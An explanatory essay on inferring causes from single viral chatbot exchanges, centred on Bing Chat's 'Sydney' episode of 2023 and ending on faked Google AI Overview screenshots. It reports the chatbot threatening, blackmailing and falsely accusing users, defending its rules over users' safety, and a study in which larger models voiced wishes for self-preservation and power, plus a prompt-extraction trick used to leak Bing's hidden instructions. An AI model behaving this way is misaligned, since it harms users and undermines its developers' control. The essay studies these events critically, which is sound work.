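# Drawing conclusions from a single publicized case of chatbot misbehaviour

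## What is being inferred when one chatbot exchange is taken as evidence?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a network that a company has trained on an enormous amount of text. Occasionally a reply is bad enough that a screenshot of it spreads widely. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, for example, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. People usually draw a conclusion from such an episode, which may be one publicized exchange or a short run of them. Some commentators decide that the model is hostile. Others conclude that everything the same developer makes is hostile too, or blame a particular way of training. Some of these conclusions claim much more than others, but people often base all of them on the same screenshot.

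How much can be inferred from the screenshot depends on what lies between a trained network and the words on a user's screen, which is more than most readers would guess.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

Developers start with pre-training, in which they adjust an untrained network over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token. The resulting base model already has most of the finished product's knowledge but no settled way of answering people. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures. The largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more of better-chosen text.

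Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a base model on ideal answers from people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the rewards favour answers that people rate highly, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People sometimes use "RLHF" too loosely, to mean all of post-training. The post-training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages, and RLHF comes last, after stages for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. It is used there to improve the open-ended quality of answers that no automatic check can score.

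Developers save the network many times during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team released 380 checkpoints for the six models in its model family. Four of the six share one pre-training corpus and recipe, but the team reports that its recipes differ most across model sizes in post-training. A product can also move to a new checkpoint without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year.

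The user interacts with a product built around a checkpoint. The operator has usually placed a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally can't see, before the user's first message. The product may add notes from earlier conversations (memory), web pages fetched by a search (retrieval) and results from other tools. Together with the conversation itself, these make up the context, and the model's reply depends on all of it. The same context can yield different replies, because the model computes a probability for every possible token at each position and the software normally draws one at random. A filter may then block or replace the reply. The company may also be running an A/B test, in which it gives different users different versions at the same time to compare them.

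Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sorted the machinery around a chatbot's model into nine layers and measured their combined effect. They sent identical test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the consumer websites and through the API, the programming interface that lets developers reach a model without most of the product around it. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts to the API requests barely narrowed that gap. On the websites, two runs of the same question in fresh chats were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. The researchers could not confirm that the websites and the API used the same model checkpoint, because the companies do not generally disclose it.

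The difference between the API and the chat interface can be far larger for conduct than the few points seen on test questions, and it doesn't always run in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Human graders found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, endorsing the delusion) from ChatGPT-4o through the API as through the ordinary chat interface. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse through the chat interface than through the API. So one can't correct for the product layers by assuming they always soften the model's behaviour. Retrieval can also differ. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, reports that ChatGPT and Gemini each displayed systematically different mixes of sources through the API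 and the chat interface, although the model settings may have differed too.

### Five claims of rising strength

In an invented case, a rail company runs a support chatbot on a model licensed from an AI developer. A passenger posts a screenshot in which he asks, for the third time, for a refund on a cancelled train. The reply in the screenshot is: "Ask again and I will send your home address to everyone on that train." By evening, half a million people have shared it. They might be asserting any of the following.

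1. The exchange took place: these words appeared in reply to that message.
2. The product did this: the rail company's chatbot, as supplied, produced the threat without the passenger arranging it.
3. The model does this under ordinary conditions, whichever company's product it sits in.
4. The model family shares the trait.
5. A training method, RLHF for instance, causes it.

The screenshot alone is weak evidence for even the first inference. Anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it, and a crop removes whatever came earlier. The company's server log would settle whether the exchange is real. Even if it is, the passenger may have prompted the threat. Forty messages earlier, he could have asked for a comedy sketch with a vindictive ticket inspector, in which case the chatbot was doing as he asked. To attribute the threat to the product, an investigator needs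 the whole conversation and any standing instructions in the passenger's account.

Even if all of that checks out, the cause may lie outside the model. The rail company wrote its own system prompt, which may have told the chatbot to discourage repeat refund requests by any means, or retrieval may have fetched a forum page full of threats. Passengers would have a fair complaint against the rail company either way, but the same model in a bank's chatbot might never produce anything similar. The third claim therefore requires trials of the same model with a plain system prompt, fresh conversations and ordinary requests, and enough of them to be informative. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute of research on deceptive AI, distinguishes between capability and propensity. A capability is what a system can do, for example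 when someone instructs it to, and a propensity is its tendency to do it uninstructed. If someone instructed the chatbot to make threats, the exchange shows only that the model is capable of making them.

If the trials produce a threat in one of 2,000 ordinary refund chats, that result applies only to the checkpoint tested. The developer's other models need their own trials, since models with the same pre-training can have quite different post-training. Even if all of them produce threats, the cause is still unknown. It could be shared pre-training text, fine-tuning examples or reward signals.

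Blaming RLHF requires comparing checkpoints that differ in RLHF and in as little else as possible. Some open models come close to allowing this. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three base models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, is especially useful because two separate lines of post-training start from the same base, and a third applies reinforcement learning to that base with no fine-tuning first. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares the base, fine-tuned and "aligned" versions of seven lineages, 21 checkpoints in all. But the aligned versions were not all trained by the same method. In four lineages they come from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and in at least one other from reinforcement learning. A pattern across all seven would therefore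 implicate post-training in general more than any one technique. Outsiders rarely have such checkpoints for closed commercial models.

If one step fails, the claims above it lose their support, but they may still be true. The passenger, for example, might have forged a picture of something the model really does.

### Confounds and likelihood ratios

The comedy sketch, the refund instruction and the forum page are all confounds. A confound here is a factor other than the claimed cause that could have produced the same observation. Statisticians use a stricter definition, in which confounding is present, roughly, when the cases that received the supposed cause would have turned out differently from the rest even without that cause. (*On the definition of a confounder* (2013) points out that statisticians have a clear formal definition of "confounding" but no agreed definition of "confounder".)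 A single exchange has no other cases to compare it with, so this section uses the looser definition.

The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early twentieth century, and Summerfield and colleagues retell his story. Hans stamped out the right answers in front of crowds, but his trainer was unknowingly cueing him when to respond. The stamping was real, but the crowds misunderstood what produced it.

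A list of confounds doesn't tell anyone how seriously to take each one. For that there is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation gives no help in choosing. To use it, multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the rail chatbot handles a million conversations. In 10,000 of them the user asks it to play a villain, and half of those contain a threat, which makes 5,000 threats. The other 990,000 are ordinary conversations, and one in 10,000 of those contains a threat, which makes 99. The likelihood ratio for role-play over ordinary use is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of role-play, 1 to 99, gives odds after seeing a threat of 5,000 to 99, or about 50 to 1 in favour of role-play.

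Then the full log arrives, and it contains no request for a villain. Such a log might appear in every ordinary case but in only one role-play case in a hundred, where the user had put the request in a settings page that the log leaves out. The log is then 100 times as likely under ordinary use as under role-play, which reverses the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of ordinary use. The figures are made up, but they show why the log is much stronger evidence than another hundred thousand shares of the screenshot.

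Even if a well-behaved model would almost never produce such a reply, it does not follow that a model that did is almost certainly not well behaved. Lawyers call this inference the prosecutor's fallacy. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and probability for advocates* explains it with an example credited to John Maynard Keynes, in which the Archbishop of Canterbury deals himself a straight flush on the first hand of poker. An honest dealer does that about once in 72,000 hands. Hardly anyone would conclude that the archbishop has only a one in 72,000 chance of being honest, because it was so improbable to start with that an archbishop would cheat.

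The opposite error, the defence fallacy, is to use a true statistic to override the other evidence. The rail company would commit it by replying that nearly all threats come from role-play while holding a log with no role-play in it.

For claims about training, the likelihood ratio is often close to 1. For example, a threat to a passenger is not obviously more probable if RLHF produced the habit than if the pre-training text did. If the reply is equally probable under both hypotheses, the exchange is not evidence for one over the other, even if it is authentic.

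### What one authentic case proves

A single authentic case is enough to prove an existence claim, a claim that something can happen. If the log is real, the rail company's chatbot can produce a threat against a customer.

The same case also refutes any universal claim it contradicts. If the company had advertised that its assistant never threatens customers, the log would show that the advertisement was false, even if the company could produce millions of polite conversations. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry between verifying and refuting universal claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the usual example that nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white, but one black swan shows that the statement is false.

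A counterexample has to match the claim. A threat written for a comedy sketch doesn't refute the claim that "this model never threatens anyone under ordinary conditions". Popper also accepted that people can dispute an observation, since observers make errors, and he wanted an effect that others could reproduce before he would count a theory as refuted. This requirement is hard to apply to chatbots because the software draws tokens at random, so a genuine reply may not recur in a hundred attempts. But when the claim is that a model never does something, a trustworthy log can substitute for reproducing the reply.

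The company might narrow its claim to "never in normal use". That is legitimate if some possible observation would still contradict the claim. If normal use means conversations of under twenty messages with no role-play, anyone can test the claim by looking for a threat in such conversations. But if it means any use that hasn't yet led to a threat, no observation could count against the claim, and Popper would have called the amendment ad hoc.

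A single case also proves only that the observed behaviour occurred, not that a particular interpretation of it is correct. In the 1960s two researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This proves that she made those signs in front of a swan, but not that she had coined a name for the animal. She may have signed first for the water and then for the bird, and Summerfield and colleagues complain that researchers of the period recorded the most impressive feats without asking whether chance could account for them. Similarly, the rail log proves that the chatbot produced a threatening sentence, but not that anything in the system amounted to a plan to publish an address or could even have accessed one.

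Claims about frequency need a denominator, in this case the total number of conversations. One threat is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand conversations or one in a hundred million. To support a claim about cause, the reply must be compared with what the chatbot would have said without the suspected factor. The log contains only the reply given with the refund instruction in place. To learn what the chatbot would have said without it, someone has to delete that line from the system prompt and run the same request again many times.

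## What was concluded from Bing Chat in 2023, and what held up?

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chat mode built on an OpenAI model. ChatGPT had been public for ten weeks, so people could compare the two. Early users soon posted exchanges in which Bing insulted, threatened or courted them, and about ten days after the launch Microsoft capped conversations at five turns. By then commentators had blamed the size of the model, the way Microsoft had trained it, its hidden instructions and the users themselves. Enough information has become public since then to check several of those conclusions.

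### The exchanges

The trouble began on 8 February, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, typed a request that got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, or system prompt, a trick known as prompt injection. The instructions called the chatbot Sydney, an internal code name, and told it to keep that name secret. Marvin von Hagen repeated the trick a day later and posted the result on Twitter. Five days after that, he asked Bing for its opinion of him. It searched the web, found his post and replied that he was a potential threat to its integrity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1*, a long compilation of the episode, opens its examples with this exchange, including the line "My rules are more important than not harming you".

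The best-known conversation lasted two hours on the evening of 14 February. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, which left him "deeply unsettled", as Fortune (2023) reported. Roose had prompted some of what alarmed his readers by inviting the chatbot to imagine a "shadow self" and describe its ultimate fantasy, and it gave a list that included making a deadly virus. But he hadn't asked for a declaration of love, and the chatbot argued with him when he said that he loved his wife.

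Bing misbehaved in many other conversations. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. It accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, and it insisted to someone asking about a new film that the year was still 2022. After a user reported that Bing turned hostile when shown an Ars Technica article about prompt injection, Ars Technica tried it and got the same result.

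Some users met the hostility without trying to provoke it. One got a suspicious, defensive reply to a harmless question about pictures made of text characters, after only about four conversations with Bing. Another had used Bing for a week, mostly for searches and friendly chat, and had seen it turn defensive once.

People thought these exchanges were informative mainly because ChatGPT did not behave like this. Gary Marcus, a scientist and sceptic of current AI, made the comparison in a piece that Communications of the ACM republished. He called the two systems close siblings, but said that users generally had to trick ChatGPT into such behaviour, while Bing started misbehaving quickly. However, Bing had a different model, different post-training, a different system prompt and live access to the web, and people variously attributed its behaviour to each of these differences.

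### A larger model, or a missing stage of training

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected many of the clearest examples of Bing Chat's misbehaviour. He was surprised at how bad its fine-tuning looked compared with ChatGPT's, and he offered several possible reasons. A mundane one was that Microsoft had deliberately trained the chatbot to play a different character. He called another scary. Microsoft had said Bing was more powerful than ChatGPT, so it might run on a larger pre-trained model, and failures in which a chatbot acts as if it had aims of its own might be harder to remove from larger models.

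For support he cited an Anthropic study he had co-written. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* found that larger models, when playing an assistant, more often expressed a desire to preserve themselves or gain power. The effect was modest. Before any reinforcement learning, the largest models gave the self-preserving answer around 60% of the time, while the smaller ones stayed close to the chance level of 50%.

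The same study also posed a problem for this explanation. It had found that its large models were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they seemed to want to hear, while Bing was famous for doing the opposite. The critic who pointed this out had tried to reproduce the finding on OpenAI's models. Some of the models trained further to follow instructions were sycophantic, but none of the base models were. If the same held for Bing, its quarrelsomeness would suggest that Microsoft had done little to the base model.

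That would have supported Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, who had proposed that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 that had never been through RLHF. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's unreleased successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. But Gwern declined to use it as support. The public evidence consisted of partial conversations filtered through social media, with an unknown prompt and search results that changed daily, and Gwern doubted that anyone could tell from it whether Bing was 50% or 75% sycophantic. The objection was fair and applies to most of what people inferred from the transcripts, including some of Gwern's own case.

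That case had three main parts, one of which was the schedule. RLHF requires a large set of human ratings, a second model trained to predict them, and a notoriously unstable round of reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needs only sample dialogues and some working code. OpenAI had worked on methods like RLHF for years, but Gwern supposed it would not share the results. Microsoft had about ten weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, or perhaps six months counting from the summer of 2022, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, first saw the new model.

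The style of the replies was also evidence for this. Bing often restated the same preface with a small variation, a kind of repetition that is common in base models and that human raters mark down. It also failed to recover once a conversation had gone wrong, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. A model that has learned only by imitating good dialogues has had few examples of how to recover from a bad one, so each strange reply becomes part of the context for the next, and the replies get stranger.

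Finally, Gwern drew on Microsoft's own account of how it had made Bing safe. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering for the new models, described fine-tuning done with OpenAI, a simulator in which the model played hostile users in thousands of conversations, and automatic grading of the results. She did not mention RLHF. This is weaker evidence than Gwern suggested, because many practitioners use "fine-tuning" to include reinforcement learning. Gwern also took the thousands of conversations as a sign that Bing broke easily, but these were attempts to provoke it, and Bird did not say how many succeeded.

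The hypothesis spread quickly. Simon Willison shared it with his readers in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, adding that it matched some of his own suspicions.

Marcus discussed a wider range of possibilities, including four from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan: a new model with no guardrails, a filter that Microsoft dropped because it was too annoying in a search engine, a filter switched off on purpose to collect feedback, or a mistaken belief that a good prompt would be enough. Marcus added a fifth, that Microsoft had applied RLHF machinery trained for an older model to a newer one, where it didn't work. Reinforcement learning can be that brittle. For example, DeepMind's Atari-playing system set records but failed when someone moved the paddle a few pixels.

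Marcus's possibility matters because it changes what Bing's threats show about RLHF. They are evidence that RLHF fails on larger models if Bing had been through it, but not if it hadn't, as one of Gwern's readers noted with some relief. The transcripts are about equally likely either way. Gwern also described an intermediate case, in which later fine-tuning on dialogues largely undoes earlier RLHF and a user could not tell the model from one that had never had any.

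### The prompt, the dialogue data and the long conversations

Other people blamed the system prompt that Liu and von Hagen had extracted. For a while it was unclear whether the text was real. Gwern called it fake because a chatbot asked for its instructions can make some up, and because the text seemed to describe abilities Bing could not have. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, had also remarked that the real prompt would contain "few-shots", meaning short sample dialogues for the model to copy. The published versions had none.

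Another user disagreed, having extracted the same text many times without Bing searching the web. The text had also changed when Microsoft updated the product, as a live prompt would but text memorized in training would not. The same user then recovered one of the missing sample dialogues by asking for it in an encoded form. Microsoft had already settled the main point on 14 February, when its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the rules were genuine. Gwern retreated to the position that the leaks were neither wholly real nor complete, and they probably were incomplete.

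The prompt existed, but it is unclear whether it caused the hostility. It almost certainly explains some odd phrases. Bing would describe its rules as "confidential and permanent", words that came from the prompt, when nobody had asked how long the rules would last. An instruction to guard the rules might also have made the model treat a question about them as an attack, which would fit the threat to von Hagen. But that instruction did not tell the model to threaten people, and it doesn't explain the declarations of love. The missing sample dialogues are a bigger gap, since an argumentative sample could have set the tone for everything after it. Microsoft has not published a comparison of Bing's behaviour with and without the suspect lines.

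The explanation from dialogue data starts with Bing's constant emoji, strings of short sentences and reports of its feelings. Gwern pointed out that Microsoft had huge collections of casual conversation from years of building chatbots, including Xiaoice, which young people in China used for small talk. If engineers fine-tuned the new model on those conversations, an argument with a user would lead it to imitate the arguments in them. A commenter replying to Hubinger suggested more simply that training the model to use emoji was enough to make it imitate the sort of person who uses a lot of them. Both ideas fit the style of the replies well, but they were guesses about data that Microsoft has never described.

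Microsoft published its own account about a week after the launch. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. Microsoft explained that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

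Parakhin gave a more specific explanation on Twitter, writing that the software had a problem with tagging, so in a long exchange the model mixed up who had said what. If a user had been rude for several turns, it might predict the user's next message instead of composing a reply. The team had noticed the problem late because most people asked only one to three questions. This mechanism is real and testable, and it explains some of the hostile replies better than any theory about the model's character.

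Long conversations and mirroring of the user's tone don't explain every case. Bing threatened von Hagen after he asked it about himself, and a search result triggered the threat. Mirroring also can't explain why Bing professed love to a man who was trying to change the subject. The five-turn limit did make such exchanges rarer, but Microsoft made other changes in the same period. Bing began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings, and a revised prompt included an instruction to do the same when it disagreed with the user. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from shorter conversations.

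Microsoft's account was also largely compatible with Gwern's. One would expect a model that learns by imitation, and never learns to recover from mistakes, to fail especially in long conversations. The missing training could explain why the model was able to produce threats, and the length of the session why they appeared when they did.

Live search made the evidence even harder to interpret. Once newspapers and social media had described Sydney, asking Bing about Sydney could fill its context with reports of its own worst behaviour, and it might then continue in character. Gwern warned that comments on the episode, including Gwern's own, were appearing in Bing's search results by 16 February, so exchanges after that date are not independent of the ones that made the news. People have since coaxed Sydney-like speech from several later models, including the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1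 in 2024, but this is not independent evidence either, because those models' training text contained the story of Sydney.

### The complaint from India

In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) linked on 20 February to a thread on Microsoft's support forum dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Willison described a user in India complaining about a rude new chat mode in Bing, which argued, denied the obvious and kept returning to a fictional battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. A second Fortune (2023) article quoted more of the exchange. When the user, posting as Deepa Gupta, threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed".

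A user had reported this behaviour on Microsoft's website eleven weeks before the launch, which undercut what Microsoft's people were saying. Parakhin had written that Sydney ran for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things were impossible to discover in the lab. Scott may have been right in the narrow sense that a user discovered this one, but Microsoft had the user's report before the launch.

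The complaint may also help identify the cause, depending on which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Parakhin said that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, an older language model that Microsoft had built with the chip maker Nvidia, and that the product had changed gradually since. If Gupta's Sydney ran on one of those older models, then the hostility predated GPT-4, and the possible causes are whatever the two versions shared, such as the prompt, the dialogue data or the persona. There would then be much less reason for Hubinger's worry about larger models. If Gupta was already talking to GPT-4, the complaint doesn't narrow down the cause in this way.

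For years, Microsoft's account supported the view that the Indian tests used the older models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing tested in India in 2022 contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had also heard that Microsoft began the tests without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying the tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model.

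In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that repeated the claim. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft had now confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The magazine's passage, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, is less exact, referring to "an early version of ChatGPT" released without a required safety review.

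The confirmation removes the best reason for thinking that the hostility predated GPT-4. It doesn't show that Gupta's conversation ran on GPT-4, because no one has published a log that identifies the model. Anyone who relied on the company's 2024 denial to clear the new model was relying on a false statement, and no other evidence was available.

### What Microsoft confirmed, and what people inferred

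Before March 2023, outsiders could only guess which model Bing Chat used. Microsoft called it Prometheus, and Nadella would say only that it was the next generation. Some people argued that it was GPT-3.5 because the leaked prompt listed the same 2021 knowledge cutoff as ChatGPT's. An anonymous informant told Gwern that it wasn't GPT-4, and Gwern wavered for a time, suggesting it be treated as a GPT-3 with more training.

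On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model", GeekWire reported. In a second version of the announcement, *Confirmed*, Mehdi wrote that Bing was running on GPT-4 "customized for search". Neither statement mentions RLHF.

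Gwern nevertheless added a note that the hypothesis of "a non-RLHFed GPT-4" had now been confirmed, though only the GPT-4 part had been. Further down in the note, Gwern wrote more carefully that Microsoft had received a partly trained copy with "little or no" RLHF.

On 1 March, Parakhin explained that a new switch between chat modes involved several changes, including "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern took this to mean that RLHF had arrived only then. But Parakhin could equally have written that about replacing one RLHF model with another, so the remark barely favours one reading over the other. It does show that Bing was using some form of RLHF by March.

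The Wall Street Journal's report on Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership is stronger evidence. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 about releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 without more training, and said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. Jacob Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, judged that the warning was right, since Microsoft had to restrict Bing soon after the launch. Gwern called the report further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. "More training" could mean that, but it could also mean continuing RLHF that had already begun.

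Judging by the timing, Bing's model probably had less RLHF than the finished GPT-4. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022 and then had about six months of fine-tuning with human feedback before release. Bing used an "early version", which presumably had not had all of that fine-tuning. No one at OpenAI or Microsoft has publicly confirmed the stronger inference that Bing's model had no RLHF.

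OpenAI put the finished GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March, and no comparable run of threats followed, so Sydney's behaviour was not an unavoidable result of the model's size. This is still compatible with Hubinger's worry. He had suggested only that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models, and specialists had worked on GPT-4 for six months. Testing his suggestion would require models of different sizes with the same post-training.

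### Did the threats mean anything?

People who agreed about the training still disagreed about how to interpret a chatbot's threats. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected to Hubinger's examples, arguing that the literal meaning of a model's output need not correspond to anything in its computation. A network that produces the sentence "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" may not be thinking about that at all. He argued that better evidence would be an output that actually got someone killed, or that was at least optimized to do so.

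One reply was a likelihood-ratio argument that people who are not trying to kill you very rarely say they are, so the statement must be some evidence of intent even if murder was improbable to begin with. Wentworth's defenders answered that an actor playing a villain says such things without meaning them, and that real murderers seldom announce their intentions.

The likelihood argument is correct in form, but it relies on probabilities drawn from human behaviour. A chatbot with no plan could produce the threat quite often if it was trained to continue text, was halfway through a quarrel, and could draw on many stories about robots. If a chatbot with a plan would produce the threat no more often, the threat is no evidence of a plan. Nobody had measured how often either kind of chatbot would produce it.

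A more cautious critic agreed that the threats were probably empty but thought Wentworth was too sure that the words implied nothing at all, since no one had a principled way to tell a hallucinated threat from a planned one. Others thought this distinction might soon stop mattering. Engineers were already building systems in which a language model writes a plan and a robot carries it out, and a robot in such a system could act on a threat even if the model was only playing a villain.

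Someone did suggest a way to test whether Bing's hostile words would lead to a hostile act. A user would tell Bing that reading a certain actor's name would kill him, then provoke it and see whether it printed the name. One user tried this in about five conversations and never saw the name. In most of them, Bing's replies began to sound annoyed and it ended the conversation. That is very few trials, and Microsoft had apparently added the ability to end conversations that same day.

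Hubinger replied to Wentworth that his claim did not depend on intent. By "misaligned" he meant that the model was doing things Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want, and he had chosen his examples on that basis. Wentworth accepted this criterion entirely but thought many of the examples were too easy to misread. There was also some argument over whether Microsoft would have minded rudeness most, since a false answer that someone relied on could lead to a lawsuit. But ChatGPT also gave false answers, and the hostility was new. The case for misalignment is easy to make on Hubinger's criterion, because Microsoft said publicly that the tone was unintended and then changed the product to remove it.

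### What people took it to show about AI risk

Some people drew large conclusions. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was the type of system he expected to become existentially dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the Roose conversation in July 2023 when he asked US senators for stronger regulation.

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who had earlier sat on OpenAI's board, was more measured. He began by acknowledging that he had no access to Bing and was relying on tweets and articles. On whether Bing's behaviour was a first sign of the dangers he had been writing about, he answered "yes and no". He said "no" partly because he thought the model was more likely acting out a kind of story from its training text than pursuing goals it had developed. He agreed with Gwern that it had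 probably had less of the training that makes a chatbot polite, which might be simple to fix, and he saw no risk of a global catastrophe from Bing itself.

Karnofsky's "yes" was about the industry, in which companies were racing to build ever larger systems with little idea of what went on inside them. He found it disturbing that no one could clearly explain Bing's behaviour. This part of his argument doesn't depend on what caused the behaviour, because his evidence was the lack of an explanation. He also predicted that Bing would act less strangely with time, and warned that this might be falsely reassuring.

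The careers charity 80,000 Hours reached a similar view for different reasons. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* granted that Bing did things its designers did not want. But the catastrophes that worried its author require a system that has goals and seeks power to achieve them, and there were more mundane explanations for Bing's behaviour. Even if Microsoft had used RLHF, it might have had too little data, poor data or an inferior version of the algorithm. Bing looked half-trained, since it refused to discuss racist topics and ended its worst threats with smiley faces.

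The same article treated Bing as evidence that companies in a race would release products before they were ready, but as poor evidence that they would release something truly dangerous, because Bing wasn't dangerous and the incentive to be careful should grow with the danger. It compared the launch to that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a video game notorious for its bugs. Its author disclosed having a brother, Jacob Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI. Three years later The New Yorker quoted Hilton on the missing safety review in India, which he said had been "kind of completely ignored". The comparison with a buggy game now looks somewhat generous, because Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a safety review and Microsoft went ahead without it.

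People who worry about AI risk often hope for a "warning shot", an accident alarming enough to make everyone take the danger seriously but small enough to survive. Many of them thought Sydney might be one. Gwern argued that it could not work that way, in a comment that Gwern's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* dates to 2024. On this view, calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people who already believe in the danger see a warning, while everyone else sees a minor bug that someone can patch. A promise to worry after a warning shot is therefore circular, because people will only count an event as a warning shot if it convinces them.

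An objector proposed a non-circular definition, under which an event counts if only luck kept it from being lethal, like a bullet that misses. Gwern replied that public reaction doesn't follow any such standard. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody and set off a huge backlash, while several worse nuclear accidents are now obscure. This reply is about how people respond, so it doesn't refute the objector's definition. Sydney doesn't meet that definition, because Bing had no means of carrying out its threats and no one came close to dying.

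### How the conclusions fared

| Conclusion | What it concerns | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Bing turned hostile on users who had not asked it to play a villain | The product | Supported by many users, by Ars Technica's repetition and by Microsoft's admission of an unintended tone |
| Bing ran on GPT-4 | The model | Supported; Microsoft confirmed an early version |
| Bing ran on the same model as ChatGPT | The model | Refuted by the same confirmation |
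| The leaked prompt was an invention | The product | Refuted by Microsoft, though the leak was incomplete |
| Long conversations caused the hostility | The product | Supported as one cause, but not as the whole explanation |
| The model had been through no RLHF | The training | Never settled; less RLHF than the finished GPT-4 is likely |
| Such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models | The training | Never settled by this case |
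| Dialogue data or the prompt produced the persona | The training and the product | Never settled |
| The threats reflected a plan | The model | Never settled; no evidence of one beyond the words |
| No tester had complained of such behaviour before the launch | The company | Refuted by the forum thread |
| The Indian tests used no OpenAI model | The company | Refuted by Microsoft's later confirmation |
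| Microsoft released Bing before it was ready | The company | Supported by the earlier complaint, OpenAI's reported warning and the quick restrictions |

The conclusions about Microsoft held up well, but they owe little to the famous transcripts. The evidence for them came from a forum post, people who talked to reporters, and the company's later admissions. Someone who read only the Roose conversation could have guessed that the launch was rushed, but could not have known that a user had reported the problem in November or that OpenAI had advised waiting.

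The remaining questions about training will probably stay unanswered. Microsoft has never published a full account of how it trained the model. In August 2024 it also removed the chat mode through which people could still reach the old checkpoint, so outsiders can no longer run new tests on it.

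## Did the exchange happen as it was shown?

Microsoft accepted that Bing had written hostile replies, so people could quickly move on to debating the cause. In other cases, it was unclear whether the exchange had happened at all. There are well-known examples of people inventing an exchange, passing off a person's writing as a machine's, editing a real exchange, and attaching a false description to accurate text.

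### Fake answers among real ones

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers that a language model composes from web results, to all its search users in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of absurd ones. The most famous, about cheese sliding off pizza, included the advice to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", as Roytburg (2024) reported in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*.

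The glue answer was real. In *AI Overviews*, its post about the episode, Google traced the glue to a discussion forum. It also admitted to an answer about how many rocks to eat, which came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. But Google said people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots", some showing dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. According to Google, those answers never appeared.

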